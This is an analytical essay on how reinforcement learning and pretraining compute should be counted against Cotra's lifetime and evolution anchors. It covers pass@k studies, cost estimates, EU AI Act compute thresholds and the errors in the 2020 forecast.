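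By the same calculation, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct. That is less than 0.7 megabytes, and its pretraining text supplied roughly eight million times as much. Yet those bits raised its AIME score about fivefold. They are also of the same order as the ten million bits that Worden thinks selection has contributed to the design of the brain. In this one respect, reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than a lifetime, in which feedback is usually more detailed. A cook who ruins a soup, for example, can usually taste that it has too much salt, which is more informative than learning only that the soup was bad.

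*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* proposes that reinforcement learning can achieve so much with so little information because all of that information is relevant to the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting a page of text has no bearing on whether it can solve a given problem, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning measures only that. As evidence, the post points out that training a model to predict its own successful rollouts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, although it supplies far more bits. The post also accepts that a few bits can change a model only slightly, which is why the method needs a strong base model and could not teach a language from scratch. But picking one strategy out of a million that a model already has takes only 20 bits.

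Feedback in words could give the learner more information than a score alone. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods in which a learner receives comments on an attempt from a person, a tool or another model, and uses them either on its next try or to update its weights. A compiler's error message is a simple example. A model can already read and respond to such a message during a rollout, but an update that uses only the final score ignores the message's content.

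### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

If reinforcement learning only selects among strategies that the model learned in pretraining, it seems a poor match for a human lifetime, in which people learn things their ancestors never knew. Researchers test whether it only selects by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 60%, which makes it far more useful, but its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 60% because it can no longer solve the other problems however many times it tries.

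Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions easier to reach without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add them.

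Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think the falling curve hides real gains. A problem that a model solves once in eight tries is already certain to count as solved in 256, so further practice on it can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had never solved became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, so the updates could only make failed attempts less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

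*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It showed that reinforcement learning changes a model so little that a straight-line approximation around the base model predicts the trained model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is not true of ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. When trained only on hard problems, the model gradually learned to solve ones the base model could not, but forgot how to solve easier ones. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' ProRL project (2025) reported new abilities after long training on unfamiliar puzzles, while studies of school mathematics, where the base model has much more to forget, reported losses.

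Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They trained tiny models from scratch on puzzle games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is more likely to work after the key has failed twice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, so they could calculate in advance how many groups of rollouts would include a winning use of the alternative tool. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80. Most runs learned the switch for all nine obstacles or for none. In one run, the model's probability of trying the alternative on a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, even though it had never tried it there. So the models needed some successes to learn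 switching, but they learned it as a general habit.

These experiments gave the model a single question or a very short game. Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer interaction with an environment might produce different results, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that it does. On four tasks in which an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both received. It was no better at single steps. In a coding task, its next action was better than the base model's in only 46.8% of the situations that the researchers gave to both models. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that figure rose to 67.3%, and the RL-trained model went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Finished text seldom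 shows how someone recovered from a mistake, so a learner would be expected to gain this skill from its own experience.

Studies that look inside the network disagree on this question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that amplifying features the model already had recovers about 80% of the gain from training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active at the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 copies of a one-billion-parameter model saved during training and found that its internal signs of arithmetic errors did not change, while its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge before reinforcement learning. But their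 first copy had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they did not examine the model before that training began.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking, no training can add an answer that was not already available. In practice, it matters whether the model would produce that answer in a feasible number of attempts. On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and it adds new ones when tasks are long or the base model succeeds only occasionally. The studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while frontier developers train much larger ones on many more tasks.

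None of this is strong evidence against comparing RL fine-tuning to a lifetime. If animal learning is mostly the fine-tuning of an already capable brain, as Karpathy argued, then a lifetime should mostly bring out abilities that evolution had already supplied.

### Skills that build on one another

The harder test is whether new skills become the basis for further ones, as arithmetic does for algebra. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.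 The models learned to reuse parts of solutions in larger puzzles and in arrangements absent from training, though some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can start this process. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-step chains learned to handle chains of three to five, while a model that had every separate skill but had seen no chains didn't improve. This conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which separate skills were enough. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model carry out plans it can already make, and that weak planning limits it on less familiar problems.

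In-context learning can combine skills too. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that success depends on the model recognising that a task has several parts and matching each skill to the right step. Anything the model builds this way must fit in one context, and Byrnes doubts that a whole subject would fit. None of the experiments discussed here involves more than a few levels of skill, whereas a person keeps building on the same skills for decades.

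### Loops at different speeds

Perhaps both candidates belong to the lifetime. Miconi (2023) argues in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* that learning a task that itself requires memory involves three nested loops. He evolved networks of 70 neurons on simple tasks whose correct response depends on two signals shown in sequence. Evolution set each network's starting weights and how easily each connection could change. During a lifetime of 400 trials, rewards altered the connections. Within a trial, the network held the first signal in its activity until the second arrived. After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn to judge whether the two signals matched, a task they hadn't evolved on. The same reward rule had achieved little in networks that hadn't evolved.

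The middle loop changes weights through reward, as RL fine-tuning does, and the innermost loop learns through changes in the network's activity, as in-context learning does. On this reading, a lifetime is the middle loop with the innermost loop running inside it. The parallel is imperfect because Miconi's outer loop selected networks for how well they later learned from reward, and pretraining does not optimize for this. However, some developers do aim for it when they choose mid-training data to make reinforcement learning succeed.

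*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats every part of a model and its training as the same kind of learning process. Each process compresses whatever it receives, and the processes differ in how often they update. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the entire corpus as its context. In a finished transformer, attention adapts to every new token, but the feed-forward layers, which hold most long-term knowledge, no longer change. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

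If "Nested Learning" is right to distinguish the stages of training by how often the model updates, no stage matches a lifetime well. A person learns at many speeds, while a released transformer has only two extremes, a context that changes with every token and weights that don't change at all. The paper proposes a continuum memory system, which divides the feed-forward layers into groups that update at different rates, so that fast groups adapt quickly and slow ones retain more. It reports that Hope, a model built with this system, has promising results on learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. But update frequency can't be the whole difference between the stages, because changing it would not turn prediction of other people's text into reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

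Most current methods keep the weights fixed or change them only occasionally. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three routes to lasting memory: further fine-tuning, longer contexts with compression, and notes that the system stores and looks up. Behrouz and colleagues say that attempts so far tend to need a lot of computation, depend on outside components, generalise poorly or make the model forget earlier skills. Stored notes do improve an agent's performance, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. In *From Memory to Guide* (2026), a system that draws guidance from remembered coding procedures raised an agent's pass rate from 29.9% to 37.1% on four software projects, with runs that averaged more than eight hours.

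In continual learning, a single model keeps learning on the job. Amodei told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, and he thinks models could transform the economy without continual learning. Patel doubts they could, because people he hires become valuable only after months of building up context.

### What should stand beside the lifetime anchor?

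If in-context learning corresponds to a lifetime, then the whole training run, including reinforcement learning, corresponds to evolution. The lifetime anchor would then no longer estimate training compute, and would have to be compared with the compute used to run a model. A model the size of Llama 3 70B would need roughly 10^18 FLOP to read a million tokens, mostly to compare them with one another. That is about a millionth of the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra's figures give for a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would take some 50 hours to read the same text, and so would use about a hundred times as much compute as the model. The model's figure is partly misleading, because the model retains nothing it read and has to process the text again for the next user.

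If RL fine-tuning corresponds to a lifetime, the lifetime anchor is a rough target for the computation in that stage alone, excluding pretraining. The target is 10^24 FLOP before Cotra's correction for inefficient engineering and 10^27 after it. Equal computation would not mean equal learning, because a brain learns from nearly everything it perceives, while most of the computation in a rollout goes into tokens that together provide less than one bit of information. The factor of 1,000 has to account for that difference, but nobody derived it with rollouts in mind.

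On Amodei's reading, neither anchor fits any stage. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both fall between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, a range too wide to narrow a forecast much. Miconi's three loops give a more usable rule, counting reinforcement learning together with the in-context learning that happens during its rollouts. This rule is the better choice for models whose weights stay fixed after release. With continual learning, the lifetime anchor would instead apply to one agent learning over a long working life, and the developer could copy the result freely.

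## How should a pipeline of pretraining and reinforcement learning be counted?

If pretraining supplies what a model inherits and reinforcement learning is its lifetime, the pipeline's total computation is the sum of the two. What to include in each part depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company planning its next model needs to know how much computation it will have to pay for. A forecaster who doubts that human text will be enough needs to know how much computation the same result would take without it. A regulator needs a total that identifies the models worth examining. Human writing, borrowed weights and failed experiments each belong in some of these totals but not others, so the totals for the same model can differ enormously.

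### From tokens to FLOP

When a network processes a token, it uses each of its *N* weights in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* FLOP. Training also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about another 4*N*. Pretraining on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly:

C_pretraining = 6 × *N* × *D*

In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its rollouts, at 2*N* FLOP per token, and then trains on them, at 6*N* per token. If it writes *R* tokens and trains on *U* of them, the computation is roughly:

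C_RL = 2 × *N* × *R* + 6 × *N* × *U*

When the model trains on every token once, this comes to 8*N* per token. *U* is smaller than *R* if the developer discards some rollouts, such as groups in which every attempt failed. It is larger if the model trains on the same rollouts several times.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, and *N* should include only those. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them per token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Using all 1.04 trillion would make the count more than thirty times too high.

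Both formulas also leave out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another. This matters little for short texts, but in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the comparisons take as much computation as the weights once a text reaches about 100,000 tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions rollouts that span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the formulas could greatly underestimate the computation for coding agents.

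Grading the rollouts also takes computation. A program that checks a numerical answer needs almost none, but a neural network that reads the whole solution can need a lot. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided the computation for reinforcement learning into writing rollouts, updating the model and grading. For a model with 3 billion weights and simple rule-based grading, training rewards were highest when updates took about 72% of the total, close to the 75% that the formulas give. With a 7-billion-weight network as the grader, the share for updates was about 44%. The formulas account for most of this drop, since the grader needs 14 billion FLOP to read a token that the smaller model wrote with 6 billion. Wilhelm and Kao trained only small adapters, on mathematics problems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Their advice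 to report the three parts separately still seems sensible, because two runs with the same total can contain very different amounts of practice.

### An invented model

A hypothetical model has 10^11 active weights. It pretrains on 2 × 10^13 tokens, generates 10^13 tokens of rollouts, and trains on each rollout token once.

Pretraining: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Reinforcement learning: 8 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

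Total: 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP before the correction for inefficient engineering and 10^27 after it. The pipeline's total compute is 20 times the uncorrected figure and 1/50 of the corrected one. The reinforcement learning alone is 8 times the uncorrected figure and 1/125 of the corrected one. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is 5 × 10^15 times the total, so even a hundredfold error in the formulas would hardly affect that comparison. These ratios don't measure how capable the model would be.

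The same amount of computation tends to cost more money in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Chips spend much of their time idle during reinforcement learning, because generating text one token at a time uses less of their capacity than processing many tokens at once. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers achieve 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

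If a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 25% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, pretraining the hypothetical model would cost about $27 million. Its reinforcement learning would cost about $45 million at 10% of peak speed and $150 million at 3%. Reinforcement learning could therefore account for 60 to 85% of the total cost while using 40% of the FLOP.

### Data written by other models

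A developer can also train on text that another model generated. If that model has *M* active weights, generating *S* tokens takes 2 × *M* × *S* FLOP, whether or not the developer keeps them.

The hypothetical model could serve as a teacher, generating 10^12 tokens to train a student model with 10^10 weights. Training the student would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the tokens would take 2 × 10^23, more than three times as much. If the developer kept only one token in ten, generating enough of them would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each of these figures is at most a tenth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

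The right figure again depends on the purpose. For a company that already has the teacher, or can buy its answers, the student takes little compute to produce. But 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the training plus the writing) would not be enough for a company without access to a teacher, because the teacher has to write the lessons. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model, for example, learned from R1's worked solutions and so depended on R1's much larger training.

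The teacher can be the same model given a hint. In a method Cursor describes, it finds a mistake in a long rollout, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and inserts a hint at that point. Training then moves the model's behavior without the hint towards its behavior with the hint. This takes some extra computation. Cursor also makes practice tasks by having an agent delete a feature from working software, which the model being trained then has to rebuild. The computation spent on making these tasks should be counted with reinforcement learning, even though the formula for rollouts doesn't include it.

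### The brain time behind the text

The invented model's 2 × 10^13 tokens correspond to about 1.5 × 10^13 words. Suppose people composed all of them at 20 words a minute, using brains that perform 10^15 FLOP per second:

1.5 × 10^13 words ÷ 20 words per minute × 60 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second = 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP

That is 1.4 million years of continuous writing and more than 2,000 times the computation in the pipeline, but still less than a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

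This is another illustration, and a rough one. The estimates of the brain's speed that Carlsmith surveyed would put the answer anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^35 FLOP. The estimate is too high in that it treats copied and automatically generated text on web pages as if someone had composed it. But it also includes only the time spent writing, so a 5,000-word paper on a ten-year clinical trial would count as about four hours' work.

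A forecast of what the next model will cost should leave out the work that went into producing its training text. That work is already done, and nobody has to repeat it when another company trains on the same pages. The forecast should include what the company pays to collect and filter the text, and sometimes for permission to use it.

If the text didn't already exist, commissioning its 1.5 × 10^13 words at $30 an hour would cost $375 billion, about 14,000 times as much as the pretraining run. The forecast should include the wages developers pay people to write training material. They already pay for some, and may have to pay for more if good existing sources run out, as Sutton says many have.

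For an AI trained without human data, the forecaster can't count the text as zero compute, because something else would have to provide what the text provides. But 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP could be a large overestimate or underestimate of the compute needed to replace it. It could be too high because much of what people write is irrelevant to any particular goal. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the standard openings of Go in days without any text about them. The figure could be too low because the people who wrote the text had brains shaped by evolution and an education provided by others. A developer without human data would have to find a substitute for those as well, either by designing a good enough learner or by some kind of search.

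The invented model could write 2 × 10^13 tokens of synthetic text with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11,000 times less than the estimate for human brains. But an AI trained only on that text would still be using human data indirectly, because the invented model learned to write from people.

### The prior plus the lifetime

A forecaster can avoid most of these confusions by always writing the total in the same form:

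total = cost of the prior + cost of the lifetime

When a developer trains on human text, the pretraining run counts as the prior and the reinforcement learning counts as the lifetime, including whatever the model learns in context during its rollouts. For an AI trained without human data, the prior is whatever replaces both the text and the evolved brains that wrote it. Cotra's figures for a person are 10^41 FLOP for the prior, which is evolution, and 10^24 FLOP for the lifetime.

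The form makes it easier to notice when someone has counted a prior twice. If pretraining substitutes for evolution, a forecaster who adds the evolution anchor to a pipeline that already includes pretraining counts the same thing twice. Adding the brain time that produced the text to the evolution anchor is a smaller version of this mistake, because the anchor already includes the writers' brains.

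Double counting also happens when several models share a base. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Suppose a company took three copies of the invented model's base and trained each separately with reinforcement learning. It would use 1.2 × 10^25 + 3 × 8 × 10^24 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Adding up the three models' individual totals would count the pretraining three times and give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds too much.

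Leaving the prior out is just as misleading, and it is easy to do with Cursor's models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published, so it got its prior without paying for a pretraining run. Cursor's bill is a fair guide to what another company could do with Kimi's weights, but a much poorer guide to what such a model would cost if nobody gave the weights away. Cursor is already taking on the expense of pretraining by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

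Someone who treats the lifetime anchor as all the compute needed for human-level AI makes the same omission, since that anchor includes almost nothing for what a baby inherits.

The compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning can be added together, but the benefit of each depends on the other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could repeat the whole pipeline many times. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on records of human games, trained them on worked examples of how to consider possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

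They summarised the results for a model of size *N* pretrained on *T* tokens in one formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning. The first term is the score a model reaches with that amount, which is higher for models that predict human moves better. In the second term, *g* is the gain from each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and it is larger for models pretrained on more games. A better prior therefore raises both the score at C_ref and the gain from further reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush, Cursor) likewise reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved later reinforcement learning.

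When Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to weakly pretrained models, the models improved little. So a developer can't cut pretraining by much and make up for it with reinforcement learning.

### How large is the lifetime term in practice?

The ratio of reinforcement learning computation to pretraining computation doesn't depend on the model's size, because *N* cancels out. If the model trains once on each rollout token, the ratio is 8*R* / 6*D*. The two stages use equal computation when the rollouts contain three-quarters as many tokens as the pretraining text.

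DeepSeek-R1-Zero was far from that point. If its 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens each, they contained 53 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain its base model. Its reinforcement learning would then have taken about half a percent as much computation as its pretraining, so counting only that stage would leave out more than 99% of the total.

Few developers publish enough to repeat this calculation. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used for reinforcement learning on the o-series, its first reasoning models. For a study of the company's spending in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that it was between 1 and 30% of the computation used for the base models.

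Cursor's models are at the other extreme. Digital Applied, a marketing agency's blog, reports that Cursor's training of Composer 1.5 used more computation than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta interprets Cursor's launch graphic to mean that about 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's own training (*Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*). That share includes both further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning, so it is an upper limit for the lifetime term.

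| Model | Later training compared with original pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 0.5% | Calculated, assuming 10,000 tokens per rollout |
| OpenAI's o-series, 2024 | 1 to 30% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| The invented model | 67% | Illustration |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% | Cursor, as reported by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | nearly 600%, including more pretraining | Cursor's graphic, as reported by Creeta |

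The table suggests that the lifetime term has grown from almost nothing to a major use of computation, but the two Composer models are unusual. Cursor wants a model that specializes in one kind of work and started from another developer's base model, so it had good reason to put its own computation into the later stages. Another essay from Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and the companies with the largest general models haven't published a breakdown of those models' computation by stage.

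In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning's share of computation in the best-performing runs of a 20-million-weight model rose from 5 to 32% as the total budget grew. The best share under their fitted formula is about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are for solving a puzzle at the first attempt; when a model had 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of computation. The formula covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the invented model's total, so the direction of the trend is a better guide to that model's share than the percentages are.

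### Experiments and failed runs

The formulas cover only the run that produced the finished model. Before that, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates data it may not use, and trains some models it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's R&D spending on computation goes to final training runs. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the total from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of training the models each company had released, allowing a few months between the spending and the release. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which was based on press reports of documents shown to investors.

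| Company | R&D spending on computation | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

On these figures, developing a company's models cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs alone. The estimates are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total, for instance, comes from a single video model whose cost Denain and Wu put at $5 million to $51 million. They also measured money rather than FLOP, and the multiple in FLOP is probably smaller because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

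How much of this the next developer has to pay for depends on how much it can learn from others. A company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading papers, studying its competitors' models, or just knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

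If Byrnes is right that evolution corresponds to researchers' search for a good learning algorithm, the compute counted for the prior should include that search, including these experiments. One company's experiments are only part of it, since every developer also builds on decades of published work. But the search so far has used several times the compute of the final training runs, far less than the factor of 5 × 10^15 between the invented model and the evolution anchor. If the missing algorithm is much harder to find than those already discovered, the compute used so far will be a poor guide to how much finding it will take.

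### What a regulator counts

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to identify models that need closer attention. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and that the strictest obligations, for models with "systemic risk", begin at 10^25 FLOP. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set out which computation to count.

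The Commission wants the cumulative total for the higher threshold, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, since the developer needed them to find the ten. The rule would presumably cover unsuccessful rollouts for the same reason. If a model starts from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts too.

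The Commission's count excludes some work that developers pay for, including safety tests, failed experiments, and research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Developers can also omit the training of reward models and of any teacher model used in distillation, as well as the generation of publicly available synthetic data.

| Item | Next developer's bill | AI without human data | EU cumulative count |
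|---|---|---|---|
| Brain time behind the text | No | Needs a substitute | No |
| Pretraining | Yes, unless the weights are free | Yes, on other data | Yes |
| Rollouts and updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a teacher | Only if the developer trains it | Yes, also without human data | No |
| Experiments | Yes, but fewer for a follower | Yes | No |

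Developers can estimate compute by adding up operations with the formula 6*ND* or by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Either estimate must be accurate to within 30%. The invented model's pretraining alone takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the higher threshold by less than that margin. Including reinforcement learning brings the total to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is clearly above the threshold.

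The student model's cumulative count leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. The count is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher's answers are private and 6 × 10^22 if someone has published them, although the student's abilities come from a teacher that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This exclusion can be defended because a regulator can examine the teacher separately, and counting the teacher's compute would subject every small model trained on a large one's answers to the strictest rules. But it makes a low count weak evidence that a student has modest abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models need tests and risk assessments, and updating them as the technology changes.

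The same concern applies to some of the strongest models. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relayed Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and an employee's clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large amounts of computation would be harder to enforce than their designers assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could have used more. Nesov also pointed out that estimates can differ because developers train with numbers of different precision. The Commission avoids that problem by counting every operation equally, although less precise operations are faster and cheaper to run.

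OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore measures only the prior, which is a growing problem if the lifetime term is growing.

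Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record the chip-hours used by every workload it runs and disclose how many go to each purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies allocate their computation. Counting computation this way would include the experiments that the EU count omits and avoid having to decide which model a shared base belongs to.

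Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including what it used to serve customers. At the prices and pretraining speed assumed for the invented model, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million, a little over 2% of that quarter's spending.

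## How much does the substitution change forecasts?

A forecast based on computation requires estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs and how soon a developer could afford it. Whether pretraining substitutes for evolution affects only the estimate of how much is needed. Six years of data since Cotra's 2020 forecast suggest that most of its error came from the estimate of when developers could afford it.

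### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Cotra tracked progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 effective FLOP.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year (matching her forecast for effective compute by coincidence), and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but left out the lengthening of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year rather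 than the actual 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that the computation needed to match a network called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has trained. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

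The anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. His review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, while Cotra's report gives 10^41, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the extra four orders of magnitude would take less than four years.

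### Davidson's model and Crox's check

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required but changed how quickly developers reach it. His median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a professional, was 2043, compared with 2053 under Cotra's approach. Davidson allowed for more spending on the largest training run, AI that speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and the use of enormous amounts of computation to run models after training.

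The speed-up from AI makes a large difference in this model. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, though he considered anything from ten to a hundred million times plausible. Crossing that gap takes eight years in a simple version of the model with human effort alone, compared with a median of three years in the full simulation, where AI does a growing share of the research.

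In 2025, John Crox changed the model's growth rates and the amount of computation it requires for AGI, which moved its forecast from the default of 2040 to 2030. Using Epoch AI's faster growth figures alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox then lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more computation the remaining tasks would take. Alexander presents the 2030 date as the effect of correcting the growth rates, but it also depends on the lower requirement.

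Extrapolating from what pretrained models can do is a different way to allow for the substitution. It already includes whatever human text saved, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which part of evolution the text replaced. But both the 2.5% and the distance from there to 100% are rough judgements. Davidson also notes that his model has no separate input for data, so it can't show what would happen if developers ran short of useful human text, which is when the substitution would be most likely to fail.

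### What less than 10^26 FLOP can buy

Anthropic provided more direct evidence when it disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) cites Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier. Outsiders had estimated much more training compute, so algorithms had probably improved faster than they thought.

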